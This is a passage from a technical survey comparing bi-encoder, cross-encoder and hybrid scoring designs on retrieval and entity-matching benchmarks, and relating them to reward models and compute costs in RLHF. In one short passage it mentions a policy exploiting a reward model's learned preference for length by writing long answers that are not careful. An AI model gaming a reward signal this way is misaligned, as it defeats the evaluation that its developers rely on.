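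*Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang et al.) allows the same comparison at three model sizes. It describes a bi-encoder and a reranker built from each size of the Qwen3 language model. The table gives their retrieval scores.

| Task | 0.6B bi-encoder | 0.6B reranker | 4B bi-encoder | 4B reranker | 8B bi-encoder | 8B reranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61.8 | 65.8 | 68.5 | 69.8 | 69.4 | 69.0 |
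| Chinese | 71.0 | 71.3 | 77.0 | 75.9 | 78.2 | 77.5 |
| Multilingual | 64.6 | 66.4 | 69.6 | 72.7 | 70.9 | 72.9 |
| Code | 75.4 | 73.4 | 80.1 | 81.2 | 80.7 | 81.2 |
| Long documents | 50.3 | 67.3 | – | 70.0 | – | 70.2 |

Only the two 0.6B columns compare the designs on roughly equal terms. Every reranker received the top 100 results from the smallest bi-encoder, so the 8B reranker could not recover documents that model had missed. The 8B bi-encoder searched the whole collection itself, so its small lead in English and Chinese is not evidence that separate encoding becomes as accurate as joint encoding at that size.

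At 0.6B parameters, the reranker gains 4 points in English and 17 on long documents, but loses 2 on code. The larger gain on long documents makes sense because the bi-encoder has to compress more text into one vector. Ma and colleagues also tested full web pages, averaging about 1,500 tokens, where the reranker raised the mean reciprocal rank over the top 100 results from 45.6 to 50.3.

Gaps of two or three points between released models, in either direction, may come from differences in training rather than design. The Qwen3 bi-encoders first trained on 150 million synthetic text pairs, which the rerankers did not. When the developers removed synthetic data from the smallest bi-encoder's training, its average over all English tasks fell from 70.7 to 65.6. The rerankers also learned by answering "yes" or "no" to one document at a time. Morand, Vast and colleagues trained 162 cross-encoders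 for *Building Better Encoder-only Cross-Encoders* (2026) and found that two losses that compare passages consistently beat the alternatives, including a yes-or-no loss. Changing the loss improved results about as much as moving to the next size of language model, and the choice of wrong passages used in training mattered at least as much as the loss.

A newer pair of models from the Qwen team, which handle images as well as text, shows a similar pattern. *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026) reports seven scores for a 2B bi-encoder and for a 2B reranker that reorders the bi-encoder's top 100 results. The reranker scores higher on five, by up to 9.9 points, and lower on the other two, by less than one point.

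The *Qwen3 Embedding* evaluation does not include BRIGHT, so it does not show how much joint encoding helps on queries that require reasoning. Such queries are probably closer than ordinary web questions to what a reward model has to score.

### The same pairs for both designs

All the rerankers so far worked on a list that a first stage had prepared. *Entity matching*, a neighbouring field, avoids this problem. Its models decide whether two database records, such as two shops' product listings, describe the same thing. The benchmarks are fixed sets of labelled pairs, so cross-encoders and bi-encoders can score exactly the same pairs.

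The most careful comparison of this kind is *Beyond Scale and Generation* (2026), which is by a different team from *Qwen3 Embedding*. Zhang, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on nine datasets, with at most 8,000 labelled pairs from each and five random seeds per setting. The table shows the average F1, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a model misses matches or reports false ones. The last two columns leave out two datasets whose test pairs differ sharply from their training pairs.

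| Model size | Bi-encoder, all nine | Cross-encoder, all nine | Bi-encoder, seven | Cross-encoder, seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 72.5 | 83.0 | 69.7 | 84.4 |
| 4B | 79.0 | 84.1 | 77.8 | 86.4 |
| 8B | 81.5 | 84.1 | 80.3 | 86.7 |

The cross-encoder is more accurate than the bi-encoder at every size, but its lead shrinks as the models grow, from about 15 points to about 6 on the seven ordinary datasets. The smallest cross-encoder is still more accurate than the largest bi-encoder.

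For these figures, each design started from the version of Qwen3 that suited it best. The cross-encoders did about equally well from any version, but the bi-encoders needed one that Qwen's developers had already trained to produce vectors. They averaged 77.9 over all sizes and datasets from that version, but only 57.4 from the plain language model, 26 points below cross-encoders with the same starting point. How much accuracy is lost by encoding separately therefore depends a good deal on whether "the same backbone" means the same weights or just the same model family.

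The two unusual datasets show how joint encoding can fail. One contains book records with varying fields, and 82% of the matching pairs in its test set have field combinations that never occur in training. The 8B cross-encoder found only half of the matches and scored 65, while the bi-encoder scored 86. After the researchers rebuilt the dataset so that only 17% of the matching pairs had new combinations, the cross-encoders scored about 97.

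The other dataset contains film records. In its training data, two records with the same title almost always describe the same film. In the test set, 29% of the non-matching pairs share a title, such as two records of *From Time to Time* with the same director but different years and running times. The smallest cross-encoder scored 97.6, while the largest scored 85.0, slightly below the 8B bi-encoder. The larger cross-encoders relied more heavily on the title.

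When the researchers trained 8B models on one dataset and tested them on the others, however, the bi-encoders did far worse, with an average F1 of 30.3 against 64.9. Some of that difference may have little to do with ranking, because F1 depends on a cutoff between matches and non-matches, and a cutoff that suits one dataset's similarity scores may not suit another's. The cutoff problem would not affect a reward model, since its training and use depend mainly on score differences between responses to one prompt.

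Bi-encoders sometimes beat cross-encoders on ordinary data too. *Evaluating cross-encoders for semantic similarity assessment in psychological questionnaires* (2026) compares models that judge how similar two questionnaire items are. The cross-encoders were expected to do better, but with the small language model MiniLM-L6, the bi-encoder was well ahead in both German and English. With other language models, the result depended on the language of the items.

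### Where in the ranking the gain lies

Averages over a whole ranking don't show where joint encoding helps. *Small data but Specific* (Rey-Blanco and Cruz, 2026) describes a system that matches short phrases from Spanish medical records to diagnosis codes. Many codes differ in a single detail, such as "brucellosis due to *Brucella suis*" and "brucellosis due to *Brucella melitensis*". The bi-encoder searches the catalogue of codes, and a cross-encoder made from the same model reorders its results. The table shows how often the right code appears among the top results for 3,664 phrases from the CodiESP dataset.

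| Results counted | Bi-encoder | With cross-encoder | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 35.9% | 70.9% | 35.0 points |
| Top 3 | 52.3% | 77.8% | 25.5 points |
| Top 5 | 61.9% | 79.9% | 18.0 points |
| Top 10 | 70.7% | 81.3% | 10.6 points |

The bi-encoder usually gets the right code into the top ten but often ranks a similar code first. The cross-encoder's lead grows as the test requires finer distinctions. It is 13 points when the first result only has to be in the right chapter of the catalogue, such as infectious diseases, 21 points when it has to be in the right disease family, and 35 points when it has to be the exact code.

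These figures exaggerate the effect of the design. The cross-encoder was trained on phrases from CodiESP itself, with up to nine similar but wrong codes for each phrase. The bi-encoder was trained on synthetic examples in six languages, and its loss did not use the similar wrong codes that came with them. A second dataset, DISTEMIST, is a cleaner test because the cross-encoder was not trained on it. On DISTEMIST, the cross-encoder's lead for the exact code is 17 points at the first result and less than 3 by the tenth. The lead at the first result again shrinks for coarser distinctions, to 13 points for the disease family and 6 for the chapter.

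The gap between the two systems must narrow somewhat further down the list. A reranker only reorders its candidates, so both systems score the same once the count covers the whole list. The comparison between exact codes and chapters avoids this problem because it looks only at the first result, which makes it better evidence that joint encoding helps most with fine distinctions.

### Why bi-encoders do worse on new queries

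A bi-encoder could do worse than a cross-encoder because its vectors cannot represent the right scores, or because training does not find encoders that work on new texts. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues tested these explanations in *In defense of dual-encoders for neural ranking* (2022). They trained both designs on MS MARCO and compared their performance on training queries and new queries. With large enough vectors, the bi-encoders did well on the training queries but fell well behind the cross-encoders on the new ones. Menon and colleagues conclude that the vectors had enough capacity but the bi-encoders had overfitted, learning accidental patterns in the training data.

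They also found that bi-encoders had smaller margins between the right passage and the best wrong one. Suppose a model scores the right passage 0.80 and the best wrong one 0.78. The order is correct, but if a slightly different wording of the query shifts either score by 0.03, the wrong passage can rank first. A model that separates the same passages by 0.30 would still rank them correctly. Ranking measures on the training queries don't reveal this difference, because they count both models' rankings as perfect.

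The film records suggest why joint encoding generalizes better. A cross-encoder can learn to check whether two years are equal, and this check works for years that never appeared in training. A bi-encoder has to encode each year in a vector so that the dot product falls whenever two years differ. It can learn to do this for the records it has seen and still encode a new one poorly.

Other results fit this explanation, including the steep drop from training queries to new ones that Wikum and colleagues measured on BRIGHT. Ni and colleagues found that their largest GTR model did slightly better on BEIR when trained on a tenth of the MS MARCO queries than on all of them (46.5 against 45.8), though it did worse on MS MARCO itself. They ran no cross-encoder for comparison, so their result shows that a bi-encoder can specialize too much, but not that a cross-encoder would specialize less. The most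 direct support is that a bi-encoder does better on new queries when it learns to imitate a cross-encoder's scores, even though its design stays the same.

Overfitting probably explains only part of the gap. In a later talk, *A tale of two encoders for neural retrieval*, Menon (2024) attributes the gap to both poor margins and the limited expressive power of small vectors. The clean result in the 2022 paper also holds only for large vectors. For vectors with thousands of numbers, generalization looks like the larger problem.

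### What the gap means for reward models

The responses a reward model compares resemble the top of a reranked list, in that most are relevant and they differ in details. Suppose a tenant asks for a summary of a rental contract in under 100 words, and the policy writes 16 responses. All of them summarize the contract, but some are too long, some address the landlord, and one gets the notice period wrong. Telling these apart is like choosing the exact diagnosis code within the right disease family, where the clinical system gained most from joint encoding. Best-of-N also keeps only the highest-scoring response, so it isn't enough for a bi-encoder to reliably rank the best response in the top five. Average scores on search benchmarks therefore probably understate how much accuracy a reward model would lose by encoding the prompt and response separately.

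The generalization problem would also affect a reward model more than a search engine. MS MARCO's test queries are new, but the passages come from the same collection as in training, whereas in RLHF the responses are new too. Bi-encoders fit their training data more easily than they generalize, and a good fit to the training comparisons alone would be of little use in RLHF.

However, the entity-matching results suggest that a joint reward model may not keep its lead throughout RLHF. The cross-encoders lost their lead when a cue that was reliable in training became unreliable in the test set, and the effect was worse for larger models. RLHF can produce the same kind of change. If careful answers in the comparison data also tend to be long, a reward model may learn to favour length, and the policy can then write long answers that are not careful. An accuracy advantage on held-out comparisons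 from the old policy may therefore shrink as the policy changes.

No published experiment seems to measure the gap directly on text preference data. Joint scoring is already the default, and developers have had little reason to test the alternative. A fair test would train both designs from the same language model on the same comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, then measure how often each gives the right response to a new prompt the higher score. It should include a second bi-encoder that starts from a model already trained to produce vectors, since the choice of starting model made a 20-point difference in entity matching. It should also repeat the measurement on responses from a policy trained against each scorer.

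## Designs between separate and joint encoding

Several search designs fall between the bi-encoder and the cross-encoder. Most still encode each document in advance, but replace the single dot product with a richer comparison or let the query interact with the document in some layers of the network. The best come close to a cross-encoder's accuracy, so a scorer evidently doesn't need every interaction that joint encoding allows. The usual reward model already omits some of these interactions, because it encodes the prompt without access to the response.

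### What a cross-encoder computes

A cross-encoder is a transformer, a stack of layers that keeps a vector, or *state*, for every token. In each layer, several *attention heads* update each token's state with a weighted mixture of information from other tokens. A head that puts a large weight between "villain" in the query and "Sauron" in the passage in effect matches the two words.

Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, traced these matches through a small 12-layer cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO. They ran it on pairs of passages that differ by one word, such as "Quebec is a small city in Canada" with and without an extra "Quebec" at the end. They copied one attention head's output from one run into the other and measured how much the relevance score changed. Repeating this for every head showed which heads pass on the effect of the extra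 word, and in what order.

Thirteen attention heads in the early and middle layers match query words with passage words. Two later heads spread information about the query's rarest words among the other query tokens. Four heads near the top then gather the results from the query tokens into the special token used to compute the score. The model's initial word vectors contain a component that tracks how rare each word is. When Lu and colleagues edited this component to make a word count as rarer, passages consisting of that word mostly scored higher.

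BM25 works in much the same way. It multiplies each query word's rarity by the word's count in the document, with diminishing returns for repetition and a correction for document length, then adds up the results. The cross-encoder also counts related words. Adding "Toronto" instead of "Quebec" engaged the same heads in almost the same proportions.

To test this account, Lu and colleagues fitted a simple linear formula using the rarity component and the matching heads' attention. Its scores had a median correlation of 0.84 with the cross-encoder's on queries from 12 datasets, against 0.46 for BM25. The formula ranked documents less well than the cross-encoder, with a mean nDCG@10 of 0.45 against 0.51, so it leaves out something that affects the ranking.

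*How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (2026) likewise found heads that detect both exact and semantic matches, but these heads also seem to respond wrongly to irrelevant passages that share words with the query. Word matching would do little to separate a policy's good responses from its bad ones, since nearly all of them are on topic. These studies therefore probably explain more about how a model scores relevance than about how it scores preference.

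### Removing some of the attention

If evidence flows mainly from the document to the query tokens and then to the score, a cross-encoder should work without some of its other connections. Schlatt, Fröbe and Hagen (2023), in *Investigating the Effects of Sparse Attention on Cross-Encoders*, tested the reverse flow by stopping query tokens from attending to the passage while letting passage tokens attend to the query. After fine-tuning, the average nDCG@10 on four sets of passage-ranking queries fell only from 0.619 to 0.615. When they also limited each passage token to attending to at most four passage tokens on either side, the score was 0.612. It dropped to 0.560 when passage tokens could attend to no other passage tokens.

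In *MICE*, Vast, Morand and colleagues (2026) removed connections in steps and trained a new cross-encoder after each step. The table shows their results with the language model MiniLM. The first three restrictions are cumulative, and the last row is their version of the pattern Schlatt and colleagues used.

| Attention removed | MS MARCO and related queries (nDCG@10) | BEIR (nDCG@10) |
|---|---|---|
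| None | 63.8 | 44.7 |
| From the score token to the document | 64.0 | 50.2 |
| Also from document tokens to the query | 63.0 | 49.0 |
| Also from query tokens to the document, in the first 4 of 12 layers | 62.6 | 47.2 |
| Only from query tokens to the document | 63.0 | 44.9 |

Removing either direction of attention between query and document lowers the score by about a point on familiar data. The gains on BEIR are less dependable. With a second language model, Ettin, the first restriction raised the BEIR score by only 0.4 points, and applying all three restrictions lowered it by 5.5.

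The direction of attention between query and document determines which states a search engine can reuse. If document tokens never attend to the query, the engine can compute each document's states once and store them for all queries. It can also compute a query's states once and reuse them for every candidate document if query tokens never attend to the document.

### ColBERT and LITE compare individual tokens

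ColBERT, which Omar Khattab and Matei Zaharia introduced in 2020, encodes the two texts separately but stores one vector per document token. At scoring time, it encodes the query into one vector per token and compares every query vector with every document vector. Researchers call this *late interaction*. Ji, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Document Ranking with Learnable Late Interactions*, give the formula as

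s(q, d) = Σᵢ maxⱼ qᵢ · dⱼ.

For each query token i, ColBERT keeps the largest dot product with any document token j, and it adds up these maxima. Suppose the query is "villain actor" and the passage is "Baker played Sauron", with these dot products:

| | Baker | played | Sauron | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| villain | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| actor | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

ColBERT's score is 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. A bi-encoder that averaged the same token vectors would produce the mean of the six products, 0.43. If the passage had three more words with a dot product of zero for both query words, that mean would fall to 0.22, but ColBERT's score would still be 1.5. Irrelevant words elsewhere in a passage therefore don't lower the score it gets from a short relevant phrase.

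ColBERT always scores by adding up maxima, which doesn't suit some requests. A traveller might want a plan that includes either the castle or the cathedral, but not both. If each token's vector represents only its own word, adding a word to the plan can raise a maximum but never lower one, so a plan with both sights scores at least as high as a plan with one. ColBERT can avoid this only if the encoder has already recorded in the vector for "castle" whether the plan also includes the cathedral, which means anticipating the request.

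Ji and colleagues propose LITE, which replaces the fixed rule with a small trained network. It takes the whole table of dot products, 30 query tokens by 200 document tokens in their tests, and applies small networks first to the rows and then to the columns. A weighted sum of the results gives the score. Such a network can give a high score only when exactly one of the castle and cathedral rows has a match. Ji and colleagues prove that LITE can approximate any continuous scoring function even with only two vectors per text. As with the similar theorem for bi-encoders of unlimited dimension, the proof allows encoders that training may never produce.

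The comparison on MS MARCO used the same six-layer version of BERT for every design. All the models learned from the scores of a stronger cross-encoder. The last column shows how much of the gap between the bi-encoder and the cross-encoder each design closes.

| Scorer | Vectors stored per document | Time to score 100 documents | MRR@10 | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-encoder | 1 | 42 ms | 35.5 | – |
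| ColBERT | 200 | 62 ms | 38.3 | 70% |
| LITE | 200 | 111 ms | 39.3 | 95% |
| LITE, smaller version | 50 | 56 ms | 39.1 | 90% |
| Cross-encoder | none | 10,990 ms | 39.5 | 100% |

LITE closes less of the gap between ColBERT and the cross-encoder on unfamiliar subjects. Averaged over 14 BEIR datasets, ColBERT scores 47.8, LITE 48.9 and the cross-encoder 50.9, so LITE closes about a third of the gap, compared with more than four fifths on MS MARCO. These shares depend heavily on the training setup. When Vast and colleagues trained their own ColBERT and cross-encoder from MiniLM, ColBERT trailed by 6.6 points of nDCG@10 on MS MARCO and related queries.

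### Poly-encoders and Hypencoder keep one vector per document

The *poly-encoder* stores a single vector for each candidate, like a bi-encoder, but represents the query with several. Humeau, Shuster and colleagues (2019), in *Poly-encoders*, designed it mainly to choose the next reply in a conversation, which is closer to a reward model's task than web search is. The conversation becomes m vectors y₁, …, yₘ, each a different learned mixture of its token states. To score a candidate vector c, the model computes the m dot products aᵢ = yᵢ · c and combines them as

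s = Σᵢ wᵢ aᵢ, where wᵢ = e^(aᵢ) / Σₖ e^(aₖ).

The score is a weighted average of m bi-encoder scores, with the most weight on the highest. This can handle the travel request, which a single dot product could not. Suppose the plan's vector has one coordinate per sight, equal to 1 if the plan includes it and 0 if not. With two request vectors, one can have +1 for the castle and −1 for the cathedral, and the other can have the reverse. A plan with only the castle then yields dot products of 1 and −1, weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and a score of 0.76. A plan with both sights or neither scores 0.

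Humeau and colleagues tested the designs on three sets of conversations. The table shows how often each design picked the true reply when it started from a model pretrained on Reddit discussions.

| Dataset | Candidates | Bi-encoder | Poly-encoder, m = 360 | Cross-encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvAI2 | 20 | 84.8% | 86.8% | 87.9% |
| Ubuntu V2 | 10 | 83.6% | 85.9% | 86.5% |
| DSTC7 | 100 | 70.9% | 71.4% | 71.7% |

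The poly-encoder closed about 65% of the gap between the bi-encoder and the cross-encoder on ConvAI2 and 79% on Ubuntu V2. On DSTC7, the differences were too small to interpret. Scoring 1,000 candidates on a GPU took 19 milliseconds with the bi-encoder, 57 with this poly-encoder and 2,600 with the cross-encoder. The wrong replies in ConvAI2 are random lines from other conversations, so the test is much easier than ranking several responses from one policy to the same prompt.

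*Hypencoder* (Killingback, Zeng and Zamani, 2025) turns the query into a small neural network. It stores each document as one vector of 768 numbers. A query encoder produces the weights of a six-layer network, which takes a document's vector as input and outputs its score. Scoring a document this way takes about 3.5 million multiplications, compared with 768 for a dot product, but the score no longer has to be a weighted sum of the document's coordinates.

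On queries related to MS MARCO, Hypencoder reached an nDCG@10 of 73.6, against 71.3 for a bi-encoder with nearly the same training. Killingback and colleagues did not train a matching cross-encoder, so their results don't show how much of the gap between bi-encoders and cross-encoders this closes. *Hypencoder Revisited* reproduced the gain but found a less consistent advantage on unfamiliar data. Hypencoder averaged 45.8 over 13 BEIR datasets, against 44.5 for the bi-encoder, but scored lower on several of them, including those for duplicate questions and claims about climate. Adding a query-generated network to existing bi-encoders without retraining their encoders raised nDCG@10 from 61.5 to 67.7 for one model, left a second unchanged and lowered the score of a third. A more flexible comparison helps most when the stored vector contains information that a dot product can't use, but it can't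 restore information that the encoder left out.

### MICE and DoPR store intermediate states

The remaining designs move the interaction into the transformer. MICE, which Vast and colleagues derived from their attention experiments, encodes the query and document separately for four layers. A search engine can store the document's token states after the fourth layer. In three more layers, the query tokens attend to these stored states, which stay fixed. MICE drops the other five layers of the original model.

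Built on MiniLM, MICE scores 62.5 on MS MARCO and related queries, compared with 57.5 for ColBERT and 64.1 for the full cross-encoder. It closes about three quarters of the gap between ColBERT and the cross-encoder. On BEIR, MICE outscores the cross-encoder, 49.7 to 44.0. A version built on Ettin scores slightly below its cross-encoder on both.

Vast and colleagues also measured speed with and without stored document encodings. For 128 documents of 512 tokens, ColBERT takes 130 milliseconds with stored encodings, but 498 if it has to encode the documents first. The cross-encoder takes 470. ColBERT would therefore save no time over the cross-encoder on a policy's new responses, which can't be encoded in advance. MICE takes 113 milliseconds with stored encodings and only 241 without, because it also does less work on each new document.

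*DoPR* (Dai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to large language models. It first runs the model on the document alone and keeps the one-eighth of tokens that receive the most attention from other document tokens. It then feeds the final states of these tokens back into the model as if they were a short text, and stores the resulting *keys* and *values* from every layer. Keys and values are the vectors that later tokens use when they attend to earlier ones. When a query arrives, the model processes only the query and a final score token, which attend to the stored keys and values in every layer.

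During training, an attention mask lets the query reach the document only through the selected tokens, so the model learns to store the information that matters for ranking in those tokens. The loss has the same formula as the Bradley-Terry loss. The table compares DoPR with rerankers that process the full document and use the same language models and training data. The times are for one query-document pair from a collection of COVID-19 papers, with up to 1,024 tokens per document.

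| Qwen3 model | Full reranker, eight BEIR datasets (nDCG@10) | DoPR, eight BEIR datasets (nDCG@10) | Full reranker, time | DoPR, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 54.7 | 53.1 | 41.0 ms | 14.4 ms |
| 4B | 55.1 | 54.8 | 121.2 ms | 18.1 ms |
| 8B | 55.4 | 55.1 | 150.7 ms | 18.7 ms |

Dai and colleagues report that DoPR keeps 97.1% to 99.5% of the full rerankers' scores. These percentages slightly overstate how much of the benefit of reranking DoPR keeps, because BM25 alone averages 43.4 on the same datasets. DoPR keeps 86% of the full reranker's gain over BM25 at 0.6B parameters and 97% at 8B. On BRIGHT's reasoning queries, it loses less than half a point at every size. There was no matching bi-encoder, so these results don't measure how much of the gap between separate and joint encoding DoPR closes, either.

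They also varied how many tokens the smallest model could keep during training. On two sets of web queries, the average nDCG@10 fell steeply only when the model kept a handful of tokens: it was 72.6 with the full passage, 72.5 with 64 selected tokens, 71.4 with 32, 69.6 with 8 and 64.4 with 4.

DoPR uses an eighth of the memory needed for the full document's keys and values, but it still stores far more than a bi-encoder. At 8B parameters, a short passage takes 4.5 MiB, so the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO would need about 40 terabytes. Dai and colleagues note that the benefit of reuse shrinks when a search engine rarely retrieves the same document again. In RLHF there is usually no reuse, and the reward model would have to process the whole response to create the compressed version.

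### Where the usual reward model fits

Most reward models start from *decoders*, language models such as LLaMA whose *causal mask* lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The prompt comes before the response, so the prompt tokens' states are the same in every layer whatever the response is. The response tokens can attend to the whole prompt in every layer.

| Design | Where the two texts interact | What a system can reuse |
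|---|---|---|
| Bi-encoder | Only in the final dot product | One vector for each text |
| ColBERT, LITE | After the last layer, token by token | All token vectors of both texts |
| Poly-encoder, Hypencoder | After the last layer, through a richer comparison | The document's vector |
| MICE | In the last three layers, from document to query | The document's states after layer four |
| DoPR | In every layer, from compressed document to query | The document's compressed keys and values |
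| Decoder reward model | In every layer, from prompt to response | The prompt's keys and values |
| BERT-style cross-encoder | In every layer, in both directions | Nothing |

The decoder reward model has the same one-way pattern as DoPR, with the roles reversed. DoPR puts the document first so that many queries can reuse its states, and a reward model does the same with the prompt for many responses. Reusing the prompt's states requires no compression and does not reduce accuracy. To score one response against several written criteria, a developer can put the criterion last and reuse the states of both the prompt and the response. The mask also keeps the state at the fiftieth token the same however the response continues, so one run over a complete response provides a state for scoring every partial version of it.

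Encoding the prompt alone is much less restrictive here than in a bi-encoder. According to Dai and colleagues' memory figures, the 8B Qwen3 model keeps 36 MiB of keys and values for a 256-token text. That is about 4,600 times the 8 KiB needed for a single vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers. Each response token can also attend to the prompt, so the words "Jacob Zuma" can have different states for a question about today and one about 2012, whereas a bi-encoder would give the response the same vector for both questions.

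The best evidence on how much the missing direction of attention matters comes from search. Schlatt and colleagues blocked the same direction by stopping query tokens from attending to the passage, and nDCG@10 fell by 0.004. In the test by Vast and colleagues, the same restriction lowered scores by 0.8 points on familiar data and did not lower them on BEIR. The loss is probably small for reward models too, but two differences make this uncertain. Search queries are usually a few words long, whereas a prompt can contain a long document and a dozen instructions. Both experiments also let tokens attend in both directions within each text, which a causal mask prevents.

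The mask also prevents the process that Lu and colleagues found, in which the query tokens gather the evidence and the score token then attends to them. Prompt tokens in a decoder cannot attend to the response, so later tokens have to gather the evidence. Findings about individual heads in BERT-style cross-encoders therefore can't simply be applied to a decoder reward model.

A reward model built on a bidirectional encoder such as BERT would remove these restrictions. Suppose a response reads "The president is Jacob Zuma, or rather, he was until 2018; today it is Cyril Ramaphosa." A decoder computes the states for the opening claim without access to the correction, so they are the same as for a wrong answer, and the final token's state has to account for the correction. An encoder can revise the states for the opening claim using the correction, and can also reinterpret an ambiguous word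 in the prompt after processing the response. Vast and colleagues chose encoders for their experiments partly because earlier work had found them the best choice for classifying texts.

But the encoder would have to process the prompt again for every response and run separately on each partial response. It would also usually start from a much smaller language model, because most large language models are decoders. The encoders that Vast and colleagues tested have at most 150 million parameters, while the largest decoder in the DoPR experiments has 8 billion. For a reward model that has to judge unfamiliar responses, the knowledge in a larger decoder may well matter more than attention in both directions.

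## Where the computing cost falls in search and in RLHF

Search engines save computation by reusing document vectors, but a reward model scores most responses only once. Encoding prompts and responses separately would therefore save almost no computation beyond what a joint model can save by processing each prompt only once. Reuse does save computation when developers score the same responses many times, or when the policy has already encoded the responses.

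### Counting encodings in search

Suppose a search engine has to answer 1,000 queries over 1 million documents.

| Method | Runs of the network |
|---|---|
| Bi-encoder | 1,001,000 |
| Cross-encoder on every document | 1,000,000,000 |
| Cross-encoder on each query's top 100 | 100,000 |

The bi-encoder runs once per document and once per query. It also needs a billion dot products, but with vectors of 4,096 numbers, these take only about as much computation as an 8-billion-parameter language model needs to encode five passages of 100 tokens.

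If BM25 supplies the top 100 documents, the third method needs the fewest model runs for about the first 10,000 queries. After that, the bi-encoder needs fewer in total, because the runs it saves outnumber the million used to encode the documents. Users benefit sooner, because once the documents are encoded, each query needs only one run instead of 100. *Shallow Cross-Encoders for Low-Latency Retrieval* (Petrov, MacAvaney and Macdonald, 2024) notes two drawbacks. Encoding a whole collection wastes work if users never retrieve most of it, and developers have to repeat the encoding whenever they retrain the model.

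### Counting operations in RLHF

A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it processes, one multiplication and one addition. Suppose a policy with 70 billion parameters writes 64 responses of 1,000 tokens to a prompt of 500 tokens, and a reward model with 8 billion parameters scores them. If the reward model processes the prompt again for every response, it handles 64 × 1,500 = 96,000 tokens, which takes

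2 × 8 × 10⁹ × 96,000 ≈ 1.54 × 10¹⁵ operations.

*Prompt caching* avoids this repetition by reusing the prompt's keys and values for every response, which leaves the scores unchanged apart from rounding. The reward model then processes 500 + 64 × 1,000 = 64,500 tokens. For the 8B Qwen3 model, the stored keys and values of a 500-token prompt take up about 70 MiB.

| Step | Tokens processed | Operations |
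|---|---|---|
| Generation by the 70B policy | 64,500 | 9.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| Joint scoring without prompt caching | 96,000 | 1.54 × 10¹⁵ |
| Joint scoring with prompt caching | 64,500 | 1.03 × 10¹⁵ |
| Bi-encoder of the same size | 64,500 | 1.03 × 10¹⁵ |

A bi-encoder also processes the prompt once and each response once, so it needs the same amount of computation as a joint model with prompt caching. Compared with a joint model without caching, it reduces the total operations for generation and scoring by about 5%.

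Caching saves more computation when the prompt is long. If a tenant asks for a summary of a 10,000-token rental contract and the policy writes 16 summaries of 130 tokens, the reward model processes 162,080 tokens without caching and 12,080 with it, which is again the same number as a bi-encoder. These figures are calculated from token counts, as there seem to be no published measurements of prompt caching inside a reward model.

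### What the count leaves out

The rule of two operations per parameter ignores attention, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* gives formulas for it. In an 8B model with 32 layers and states of 4,096 numbers, attention adds about 2.5% to the operation count for a text of 1,500 tokens and about 50% for one of 32,000. A bi-encoder's response tokens don't attend to the prompt, which saves about 1.6% of the scoring computation in the 64-response example.

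The count also leaves out the rest of the training step. Updating the policy takes about three times as many operations per token as running it, or 4.0 × 10¹⁶ operations in total here. The starting model usually has to process every response too, so that the policy can be penalized for drifting away from it, which takes another 1.3 × 10¹⁶. With these included, scoring is only about 2% of all operations, with or without caching.

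This share depends on the sizes of the two models. If the policy also had 8 billion parameters, generating the responses would take no more operations than scoring them with caching. Generation would still take much longer, because the policy writes the 1,000 tokens one after another, while the reward model can process them in parallel. At each generation step, the hardware loads the model's weights and the stored keys and values from memory. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies this memory traffic as the main limit on generation speed. Operation counts therefore understate generation's share of the time.

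### Measured times

*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) has the most direct measurement of how much time a reward model adds to training. On eight GPUs, a training step took an average of 131.62 seconds with a learned reward model and 121.56 seconds with random rewards, which need no model. The reward model therefore accounted for 7.6% of the step, which is the most time a faster scorer could have saved.

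Other measurements are less direct but agree. In *RLHFSpec*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that generation took more than 68.4% of the time in RLHF. The remainder covers the reward model, the starting model, a model that predicts future rewards and the training updates, so the reward model's share must be well below a third. *RELACE* (2026) describes an agent-training method that evaluates existing text in a single pass, as a reward model does. This pass took 6.85 seconds per iteration, compared with 49.16 seconds for generation and 9.03 seconds for updating the policy.

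Even elaborate scoring can take a small share of the time. The scorer in *Dockerless* (2026) explores a software repository in several steps before it rewards a coding agent. This takes up to 180 seconds, but the agent works for 2,308 seconds on average, so scoring accounts for 7.2% of the total.

Generation takes an even larger share when models write long chains of reasoning. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, found that generation took 49% of step time on ordinary responses and 58% on longer ones, and cite earlier figures from 70% to over 90%. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model with responses of up to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% with limits of 32,000 or more. Developers of such models often use automatic answer checkers instead of reward models,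 so these figures are better evidence that generation is slow than that reward models take little compute.

Scoring may add even less time if it overlaps with generation. In a million real chats that Wang and colleagues examined, the median response had 378 tokens, but one in twenty had more than 1,373. Hardware is therefore partly idle while the policy finishes the longest responses, and the reward model can use that time to score the finished ones.

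### Rewards from the policy's own hidden states

By the time the policy finishes a response, it has already encoded the prompt and response together. Guo and colleagues use this encoding in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Their scorer, SWIFT, takes the policy's states at token t from all layers and joins them into one long vector. One weighted sum of this vector gives a reward rₜ for the token. Another, passed through the function σ, gives a weight gₜ between 0 and 1. The score of the whole response is the weighted average

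R = Σₜ gₜ rₜ / Σₜ gₜ.

For Llama-3.1-8B, SWIFT has about 270,000 parameters and needs about 540,000 operations per token, roughly 1/30,000 of what an 8B reward model needs. It can also score a response as the policy generates it, because the formula requires only two running sums.

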